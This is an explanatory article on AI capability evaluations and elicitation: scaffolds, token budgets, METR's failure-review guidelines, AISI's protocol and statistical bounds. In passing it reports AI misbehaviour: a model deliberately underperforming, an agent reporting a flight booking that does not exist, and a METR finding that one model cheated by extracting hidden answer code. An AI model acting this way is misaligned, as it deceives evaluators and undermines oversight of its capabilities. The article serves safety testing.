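# Designing AI capability tests to approach worst-case performance

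## What does a test score say about what a model can do?

A capability test scores an AI model on a set of tasks to find out what the model can do. AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run these tests before and after a model's release. They focus most on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

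A test score depends on the model, the questions, and the test setup, which includes the wording of the instructions, the tools and computation the model could use, and the number of attempts it had. A determined user may put more effort into the setup than the tester did, and may get better results from the same model. Designing a test procedure whose score comes close to the best that such a user could obtain is an open problem in AI safety, separate from choosing good questions.

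### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "task" for a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria, "trial" for one attempt at it, and "grader" for the logic that scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, another language model with a marking scheme, or a human expert. It has to check the actual result, because a model asked to book a flight can report a booking that does not exist in the airline's database.

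A test's procedure is everything about the test except the model and the questions, including the scoring rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for a slightly broader concept that also includes the choice of test items.

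The simplest element of a procedure is the prompt, the instructions given to the model. Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser let the model act as well as write. A scaffold (or harness) is software that supplies the tools, keeps a memory and runs the model in a loop, so that the model can use the result of one action to choose the next. A tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Many public models refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal is scored as a failure. Some developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version they have trained to comply without the usual refusals.

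Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for getting the best performance from a model after its training. For the UK's AI Security Institute, elicitation techniques include prompting the model to think strategically, giving it access to outside tools, using scaffolds, and generating several answers from which the tester picks the best.

### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

When a model breaks into a practice server, the tester learns that it can break into that server with those tools, that prompt and that budget. That conclusion requires little more than a sound grader and some assurance that the model did not have the answer in advance. The tester learns much less from a failure, because the model may lack the ability, the test procedure may have kept the model from showing it, or, in principle, the model may have held back on purpose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability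 Evaluations* (2025) makes the same distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (successfully displaying it), so a failed performance does not imply that the competence is missing.

When a capable model scores poorly, the cause is often mundane. Anthropic describes a fault that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, and the grader checks only one particular path, a capable agent can fail because it saved the script somewhere else. Anthropic advises that, with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many trials is most often a sign of a broken task.

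Another common obstacle is a tight limit on tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge across many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12. Some of the failures at the usual limits therefore occurred because the model had too few tokens. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and the medical benchmark HealthBench, the extra tokens added almost nothing. McFadyen and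 colleagues point out that a different scaffold or a different way of using the tokens might still produce gains, so even these results don't show the most the models can do.

Scaffolds can matter more than budgets. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) cites results from an 89-task terminal benchmark on which the same model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. Someone who saw only the lowest score would badly underestimate what the model can do.

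Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A completed task shows that the system can do at least that much, but there is no principled way to tell whether a test has elicited a model's best performance. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2, where the model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a classic kind of memory error). When Google's Project Naptime put the same model into a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart add that models learn from material in their prompts, so a model that can only partly do each part of a dangerous task might learn the rest while doing it.

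They thought later models might depend less on special scaffolding, but were unsure. The fourfold range that Riegler and colleagues cite suggests that scaffolds still mattered a lot in 2026.

A failure after a thorough search is real evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose the tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that some available procedure would make the model succeed. Let d be the chance that the test finds a successful procedure if there is one. A failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1 − d. If d is 0.5, the probability falls from 50% to 33%; if d is 0.95, it falls to about 5%. Barnett and Thiergart's objection has force because d is usually unknown, and the Naptime case shows how far off a tester's guess can be.

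Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the asymmetry into a statistical model. They place dangers on a single scale and write y_t for the most severe level the AI system can really reach. Tests for anything above y_t always fail. The estimate ŷ is the highest level at which some test succeeded, so it can fall short of y_t and can never exceed it. With r(u) for the sensitivity of testing at level u, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

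P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

If r is constant and y_t is well above the bottom of the scale, the average shortfall is 1/r, so doubling the sensitivity of the tests halves it. This result depends on Bova and colleagues' assumption that there are no false alarms, which real tests do not guarantee.

### Score, worst case and reference user

Let M be a model, Q a set of questions and e a procedure. Write S(M, Q, e) for the expected score, the average the tester would get by running M on Q under e again and again. Now let B be the set of procedures open to some stated person or group, the reference user, given that user's skill, money, time and access. The worst-case capability is the best expected score that any of those procedures would produce:

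W(M, Q, B) = the largest S(M, Q, e) over all e in B.

(If B has no single best member, W is the least upper bound of the scores instead of the largest score.) As long as the tester's own procedure belongs to B, S cannot exceed W, because no procedure in B scores higher than W. The same holds for the best score from any number of procedures in B, so trying more of them can only bring the tester closer to W from below. The remaining distance between the test score and W is the elicitation gap. Its size is unknown, so some evaluators add a safety margin to the score they measured.

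A tester can only estimate S by averaging over a finite number of trials. With 100 questions, one trial each and an expected score of 45%, the standard error due to chance is up to 5 points, so a lucky run can score above S, and even above W. The inequality holds for expected scores, so a tester has to allow for chance before claiming a lower bound on W from an observed score.

W has no value until someone states B. Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 45% in a good scaffold and 60% in the same scaffold after fine-tuning, and these are the only procedures. W is then 45% for a customer who can build scaffolds but cannot retrain the model, and 60% for a thief who has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A test with the plain prompt would fall 25 points below W for the customer and 40 points below W for the thief. A test with fine-tuning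 would give 60%, which is not a lower bound on what the customer can do, because fine-tuning is outside the customer's B. If B had no limits, W would mean very little, because a user with endless resources could write the solutions into the scaffold.

Much of the apparent disagreement about upper bounds is about B. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance. The bound applies to a particular deployment and particular adversaries, so the definition does not flatly contradict Barnett and Thiergart, though it appears to. The tester replaces the people who might misuse the model with a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers, and argues that the red team is at least as dangerous as they are. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors might stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The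 team has more people and probably more skill, so if it cannot get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably cannot either. Redwood Research concedes that no developer could assemble a red team to stand in for the whole machine learning research community. The developer also has to repeat the test as methods improve.

Barnett and Thiergart accept something close to this in principle. They say testers could assess the risk of misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that access to helpful-only models and fine-tuning could give them that advantage. In practice, they considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short, and they doubted that testers could match a nation state. They also point out that stolen or published weights would put attackers in nearly the same position as testers. Both sides' conclusions therefore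 depend on how testers compare with attackers, which a test score cannot show. When a model acts on its own against its developers' wishes, there is no human attacker to compare testers with, and the model might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

### What people mean by an "upper bound"

Evaluators use the phrase for claims of very different strength. Often it means the best result anyone has demonstrated under favourable conditions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, to mean what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to work around incidental failures. In the paper's test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. This is valuable evidence, but in the terms above it is a lower bound on W, because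 another team might get a better result.

To statisticians, a bound is a limit that holds with a stated confidence under a model of the data. If an agent fails all 100 independent trials of a task, its success rate per trial is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Real benchmarks need more elaborate statistical models, and NIST, the US standards agency, has applied one family of them to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Such bounds limit S only for the procedure the tester used. The 3% bound would be just as valid if the agent failed because the task was missing a file path.

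The strongest claim would be a proof that no procedure in B does better than a certain score. This is trivial for a score of 100%, which no model can exceed, but observed behaviour is not enough to prove a nontrivial limit. In the theoretical model in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), behavioural tests give a lower bound on capability but never an upper bound, unless the tester can assume that the tested model cooperates. Redwood Research's bound also covers every procedure in B, but it rests on a comparison of people instead of a proof, so it is only as good as that comparison.

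### Why release decisions need the worst case

"Worst case" here means the worst case for safety, which is the model's *best* performance at something dangerous. This differs from the usage in engineering, where a pump's worst-case performance is its poorest.

For many purposes, an average is the right number. A company choosing between two customer-service agents wants to know how well each typically performs, and how consistently. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and notes that elicitation does not always seek a model's best performance.

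A decision to release a model is different because the developer does not choose who uses it or how hard they try. The harm may come from the few most skilled and patient users, and an average over all users would hide what those few can do with the model. An attacker may need to succeed only once. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, under which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it tried. That standard is sensible for a product, but a model that manages a network intrusion once in fifty attempts would fail it and still be useful to a criminal who can make fifty attempts.

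Kapoor and colleagues argue that what agents can do today only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so best-case results give institutions time to prepare. Publishing a model's weights is also close to irreversible, because anyone with a copy can keep trying new prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for years, and the developer cannot take the model back when one of them works.

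## Why is the procedure a separate choice from the questions?

A tester who wants a better estimate of a dangerous capability can write better questions or improve the conditions under which the model attempts them. Suppose a tester has ten fixed hacking tasks, and the model solves two with a plain prompt and one attempt at each. The tester then supplies a command line and repairs some faults in the test environment, such as a missing software package, and the same model solves five. With ten attempts at each task, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the model solves seven. Suppose also that the best procedure available to the reference user would solve eight.

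Now the tester keeps each procedure the same and swaps in ten harder tasks. All the numbers are invented, and no real tester could fill in the last row.

| Procedure | Solved, original ten tasks | Solved, ten harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 2 | 0 |
| Tools and repaired faults, one attempt | 5 | 1 |
| Tools and repaired faults, ten attempts | 7 | 3 |
| Best procedure open to the reference user | 8 | 5 |

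In the notation of the previous section, a better procedure within B raises S without changing W, so the elicitation gap, W − S, shrinks by the same amount. Changing the questions changes both W and S, so the gap can grow or shrink. With tools and one attempt, the tester misses three solvable tasks in the original set and four in the harder set. With the plain prompt, the number falls from six to five, but only because the harder set contains fewer solvable tasks. A tester could reduce the gap to zero by choosing ten impossible tasks, but would learn nothing about the original ten.

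Harder questions are useful for a different reason. A model that solves all ten original tasks gets the same score as a much stronger model, and only harder tasks can separate the two. Evaluators call such a test saturated. But adding harder tasks does not show whether a model can solve the six original tasks it missed with the plain prompt.

### Ceilings inferred from the questions

Evaluators have nevertheless often tried to set a ceiling by way of the questions. They look for tasks that the model fails and infer that anything harder is out of its reach too. The best-known scale for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

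P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Successes on long tasks push the estimate of h up, and failures hold it down. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR needs both kinds of result to bracket a model.

The difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time made almost no difference to how hard a task was for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

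A ceiling can also come from testing an easier task that the dangerous one requires. Suppose that breaking into a company's network always requires writing code that exploits a known vulnerability. A model that cannot write such code cannot carry out the intrusion. Tests of the component task are shorter and safer than tests of the full task, and a program can usually grade them.

This inference depends on the procedure. If every successful run at D includes a success at C, and the test of C gives the model everything it would have at that point in D, then W(M, D, B) ≤ W(M, C, B). But the tester observes only S(M, C, e), which is also no higher than W(M, C, B). Two numbers that lie below the same third number can stand in any order, so a low score on C puts no limit on D by itself. The tester needs a further argument that the elicitation gap on C is at most some amount g. Then

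W(M, D, B) ≤ S(M, C, e) + g.

If the score on C is 5% and the gap g is at most 10 points, the ceiling on D is 15%. If g is unknown, there is no ceiling. Component tasks help because a tester can work hard on each one and so make g small. The risk is that C may turn out to be avoidable. An intruder without exploit code might buy some, or get a password from an employee.

Testers rely on the same premise when they infer a model's ceiling from hard tasks. In the table, a tester who uses a plain prompt sees the model fail all ten harder tasks and may conclude that it can't do them, although the reference user could get it to solve five.

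### Running out of tasks that models fail

In 2026 inferring ceilings from failures became harder simply because models failed too few tasks. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded at more than 80% of the suite.

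METR put that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to the model nearly saturating the task suite. Cotra adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guessed than measured. Like any statistical bound, the interval holds only for the procedure METR used.

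As failures become scarce, each one makes up more of the evidence for the ceiling. If three of the twelve remaining failures come from broken tasks, a quarter of that evidence is spurious.

Developers have had the same difficulty with their own safety tests. Opus 4.6 saturated the evaluations that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models fell below its next danger level for AI research. The company therefore surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there. Kapoor and colleagues cite a similar admission by Anthropic that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated many of the company's most concrete and objectively scored tests.

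METR responded with harder questions. Its new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR also warns, in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

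At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a suite that needs week-long tasks now will need ten-week tasks in late 2027. Even at a moderate length of 32 hours per task, timing two experts on each of 50 tasks for human comparison takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR can estimate the durations instead, but that makes the scale less certain.

Models still fail at some tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Tests of work that calls for judgment can therefore track progress again. But to treat a failure on one of these tasks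 as a ceiling on what a determined user could achieve, testers still need an argument about g. That argument is harder to make for open-ended work, because trying many procedures and judging every result takes a lot of effort.

### Measuring an average and searching for the best

Kapoor and colleagues give a practical reason for treating the two choices differently. They argue that large sets of tasks are necessary only for measuring average performance. A best-case test needs resources and help that evaluators can rarely provide on hundreds of tasks.

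Suppose a tester has $20,000, roughly what Anthropic spent when its agents built a C compiler. If the tester spends $100 on each of 200 tasks, the standard error of the average score is at most about 3.5 percentage points. If the tester spends $10,000 on each of two tasks, the standard error could be as high as 35 points, which makes the average nearly useless. But a genuine success on either task shows that the model can do that task with those resources, which a $100 attempt might not have revealed. Spending $20,000 on each of the 200 tasks would cost $4 million.

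Staff time also limits how much help a tester can give an agent. A person can clear an anti-robot check for an agent on a single task, as Kapoor and colleagues were prepared to do in their app-publishing experiment, but not on hundreds of tasks every time a new model comes out. Comparing models over time also requires a stable procedure. If a new model exposes a flaw in a benchmark, its maintainers have to repair it and rerun the older models, or the scores are no longer comparable. A tester looking for the best performance, however, has to change the procedure whenever it hinders the model. Kapoor and colleagues use dry runs to find such faults before the main test.

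They acknowledge that a few runs cannot rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. A single success may also be luck, so they recommend reporting success rates over many attempts or per dollar wherever possible.

The argument is persuasive about budgets, but it links the choice of tasks to the choice of procedure, and the two are separable in principle. W is the average score over the whole task set under the best procedure in B, and only a lack of money prevents a tester from working hard on all 200 tasks. Testing only two is also a safety risk, because a model that fails both may still succeed at a dangerous task that the tester left out. To partly avoid these problems, the tester could spend $50 on each of the 200 tasks and the remaining $10,000 on the ten failures that matter most for safety, at $1,000 each.

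### Where the two choices interact

Each extra attempt at a long task is expensive, so choosing long tasks limits how many attempts the procedure can include. METR, which runs suites of long tasks on successive new models, warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases.

The questions also determine which kinds of help are possible. On a multiple-choice question, a helper can do little except rule out wrong answers, which gives away part of what the question measures. A task with many steps allows more kinds of help. If the test measures the ability to find a flaw in a program, for example, a person can restart a crashed server without helping to find the flaw. Internet access is harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent with web access may solve a task because it is good at such tasks or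 because it found that particular solution online. Web access could therefore be legitimate help on a new problem but reveal the answer to an old one.

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success. An attacker who gets into a server knows it at once, and so does a tester with a practice server. When METR's staff judge evaluations that a model has designed, ten attempts require ten times as much expert reading as one. Automatic grading reduces this work but can be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues note that software maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, ten bad attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. A procedure with many attempts therefore needs questions with reliable grading.

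The line between question and procedure is sometimes unclear. Adding a missing file path, as in the Terminal-Bench example, repairs a fault but also changes the wording of the question. A reasonable rule is that a repair belongs to the procedure if it restores the task the author intended, and creates a new question if it removes part of the intended difficulty. Testers will disagree about some cases, so they need to record their repairs.

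Neither choice can replace the other. If two models already solve every task, a better procedure will not distinguish them, and testing a model on harder questions does not show how it would have done on easier ones with better tools. But the two choices interact, so their effects do not simply add up. In the invented table, ten attempts with tools solve five more tasks than the plain prompt on the original set, but only three more on the harder set.

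This matters when testers change the questions and the procedure at the same time. If the tester in the example moves from the plain prompt on the original tasks to ten attempts with tools on the harder ones, the score rises only from two to three, which hides the effect of each change. METR also changed both in January 2026, when it introduced new tasks and new evaluation software together. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new horizons generally lay within the old confidence intervals. It left out some of the oldest models, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. Testers who can afford it can run the old procedure on the new tasks and the new procedure on the old tasks to see how much each change affected the score.

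## How do evaluators raise a score by working through a model's failures?

If the questions stay fixed, a tester can improve the procedure by reading the failed runs and removing causes of failure that have little to do with the model's ability. In 2024 METR published guidelines that set out steps for doing this, mainly for tests of whether an AI agent can carry out long computer tasks on its own. The goal is to estimate the performance that someone could plausibly reach with moderate further work on the model, without requiring the tester to do all of that work.

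METR shares the concern about thieves and determined users, and gives another reason to try to raise the score. A developer could adjust a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability, and this is harder to do if the tester is trying to get better performance from the model.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them, and no experiment had confirmed that failures behave as the guidelines assume. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

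### Preparing the agent and dividing the tasks

The tester begins with basic elicitation. The agent needs at least room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can see, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR also asks for basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. If a new model follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors, the preparation is incomplete. A tester with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever performs best.

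The tester also needs two separate sets of tasks. The tester can study failures on the development set and change the prompts, tools and scaffold in response, but reports the score from the test set. Without this separation, luck can look like progress. Suppose 20 prompts would each score 50% in the long run, and a tester tries each once on the same 100 questions. If chance affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. On new questions, that prompt will score about 50%.

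### Sorting the failures

METR divides failures into three kinds, according to how easily someone could fix them and whether the fix would work on other tasks.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix suits nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it or patch over it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count a success |
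| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may hurt others | The browsing tool cannot read one unusual website | Fix the most important cases, or decide to patch over them | Leave it, or patch it if the tester chose to do so |

The tester can also decide during development to patch over a particular real failure wherever it appears, including on the test set.

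Bugs in the scaffold, the task or the computing infrastructure are always spurious. The model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR suggests three signs that a habit is spurious: an attentive person without expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 could learn to identify examples of it accurately, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. By this standard, a model that always assumes its tasks should be easier than they are has a spurious problem, but METR treats it as a real limitation if a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need.

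A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if the tester can supply that knowledge in every prompt, as with today's date or an explanation of the tools. If the missing fact helps with only one task, the failure is real.

### One failed run

Suppose a task asks an agent to write a program that removes duplicate payments from a large file. The agent uses 400,000 tokens of its 5 million token budget, submits the program without running it, and fails because the program mishandles payments made around midnight.

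METR's examples of spurious failures include submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. Someone who can't program could see from the transcript that the agent never ran its code and had more than 90% of its tokens left. If the agent does the same on other tasks, the failure also meets the recurrence criterion. One general remedy is a scaffold that shows the agent its remaining budget and prompts it to check its answer.

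The tester adds this reminder while working on the development set. If the agent still submits an unchecked answer on a test task, the tester can improve the reminder and run the task again, return the agent to the moment before it submitted and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

Running the agent again may reveal a second problem. After the reminder, the agent might run its program, see that duplicates remain, and be unable to find the cause because it misunderstands how time zones change dates. The tester has to leave this uncorrected because it is a real failure. Alternatively, the agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, which METR classes as a tradeoff. If the tester had counted the original run as a success, they would have missed both problems.

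Evaluators who count a failed run as a success without rerunning it are predicting the result of a procedure that nobody has run, so the score is no longer a demonstrated lower bound on W, the worst-case capability. Rerunning the task measures the result. Suppose an agent solves 8 of 20 test tasks and fails another 5 for apparently spurious reasons. Counting all 5 as successes gives a score of 65%. If only 3 of them succeed when the evaluators rerun them, the score is 55%.

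In an overview of its evaluation resources, METR acknowledges that testers who follow its guidelines can overestimate a model's capabilities if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. They can also underestimate those capabilities if they treat spurious failures as real, or if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure. METR warns that finding and correcting failures on the test set may take a lot of labour, though it hoped an experienced small team could finish within a month.

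### Stopping, checking and signing off

Work on the development set could go on indefinitely, because fixing one problem often exposes another. METR requires the tester to fix or patch over every spurious failure before stopping. The tester must also deal with either all the major types of failure, or the five most important causes if new types keep emerging after those fixes. METR offers no evidence for choosing five.

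An outside reviewer can check this work from the transcripts. Every run that the tester counts as a failure needs a summary of what went wrong, and the reviewer confirms that the tester had a permitted reason for leaving the failure uncorrected. For example, the failure may never have appeared on the development set, or the tester may have tried to fix it there without success.

METR also lists warning signs. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of a task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the agent may sometimes crash. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that changes to the agent fit the development tasks too closely. The tester should then try a less specialised agent to see whether those changes are lowering the test score. If the score drops significantly after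 the tester excludes or reruns some runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because a developer could use such choices to make a model look safer.

At the end, the evaluators write a report declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR would ideally check both claims later. A second team would try to improve the model's performance significantly, and the evaluators would compare the performance of future agents with their projections.

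The first declaration is weaker than it may appear. In a companion protocol, METR's standard is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" performance on the test tasks. METR acknowledges in its guidelines that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week, and it doesn't ask evaluators to rule this out. Evaluators can reasonably sign this, but if thousands of people use a model, some of them will try those 100 strategies. The second team's attempt is therefore the more informative check, especially if that team has as much time and skill as the reference user.

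### What METR does now

METR still follows the outline of the guidelines. To measure time horizons, it currently chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then moves to a larger, separate test set. It runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs. In theory these would take a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks often force restarts, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review runs that other staff or automated searches have flagged as possible cheating. METR's description of the routine includes no fine-tuning or attempt by a second team.

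In November 2025, reviewing failures made a modest difference to METR's published result for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Staff read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine, but others came from tasks that were ambiguous or relied on tools the agent did not have. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This increase of about 28% was small compared with the original confidence interval, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The same change raised the horizon of GPT-5, an earlier model, by just as much, so the comparison between the two models stayed the same. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because staff had investigated only failed runs.

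For the same evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. This assurance resembles the first declaration in the guidelines. A developer is well placed to give it because it has usually worked with the model longest. But METR did not verify the assurance independently, and a developer can only share techniques it has found.

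Evaluators also need to sort apparent successes, which in at least one case affected the score far more than the failures did. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so testers who change the wording may also change the amount of cheating.

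Evaluators also need failures to work through and enough time to do so. For a quick assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper bound with them. When it assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. METR (2026) explains that its view of Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers rested mainly on one machine learning task and information from Anthropic. Such conclusions depend heavily on how well the developer elicited its own model's capabilities.

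### The AI Security Institute's protocol

METR's guidelines focus on individual failures. The AI Security Institute has worked on making elicitation experiments comparable, because a technique that helps one model on one set of tasks often transfers poorly to others. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) summarises a checklist that its researchers use in areas such as cyber security and criminal misuse.

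A researcher first establishes a baseline, the score before the new technique, against which to measure any gain. The researcher also decides what kind of analysis the experiment needs and runs a pilot study, a small trial that can expose faults before the full experiment. As in METR's guidelines, information from the final test must not leak into the development work. The checklist also includes practical matters such as fixing egregious failures, choosing suitable tools and trying all the prompting techniques that might help. The Institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms.

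Researchers at the Institute report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to avoid duplicating effort. This also helps readers judge the successes. If a team tries ten scaffolds and reports only the one that worked, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from luck or which approaches the team has already ruled out.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to this protocol. It suggests putting two to five questions in an exploratory set for experimenting by hand, about 70–80% in a tuning set, and the remaining 20–30% in a set for the final evaluation. Evaluators should record every change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they discarded. According to the Network, tuning on the data used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

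Holding back questions makes the final score less precise. With 100 questions and a quarter of them held back, the standard error can be as high as 10 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is at most about 3 points. The Network notes that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a tester with a very large set of questions doesn't need to use 70–80% of them for tuning.

The Network also tells evaluators not to look at the test set during tuning, whereas METR lets them repair spurious failures on it. The two positions are compatible if evaluators make only general repairs, such as restoring instructions that the scaffold cut off. The Network itself recommends reading failed runs to find faults. But deciding which repairs are general takes judgement, and an evaluator who makes many repairs on the test set is in effect tuning on it.

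According to the Institute, elicitation experiments also help relate a model's capabilities to malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. If researchers record what each technique requires, they can work out which gains belong in the set B for a given reference user.

### How much do prompts, tools and scaffolds add?

Early attempts to answer this question put different techniques on a common scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. Let P(C) be the score of an unenhanced model trained with compute C. If a technique raises that model's score to P(C′), then

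compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A web browser has a gain of 5 if a model with one performs as well as an otherwise similar model without one that was trained with five times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results and found that most of the techniques they examined had gains of more than 5, and some more than 20. The AI Security Institute cites a figure of five to twenty times for the improvement that elicitation can bring. These figures probably overstate what a typical technique adds to a typical task, because they describe techniques that researchers thought worth publishing, on tasks where they helped. They also come from models now several generations old.

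In 2024, METR measured the gains from its own improvements to agents based on GPT-4. To avoid giving its scaffolds an unfair advantage, it tested them on a mixture of new tasks instead of the suite that had informed their design. METR noted that the results might exaggerate the gains, because the new tasks may have been of just the right difficulty for the best GPT-4 agents. But it also thought that someone could probably improve the agents considerably more, especially with access to the model's weights. Such access allows further training, which can bring out abilities that prompts and scaffolds do not.

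In a newer experiment, METR (2026) found no clear gain from switching between good scaffolds. It compared its two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated action.

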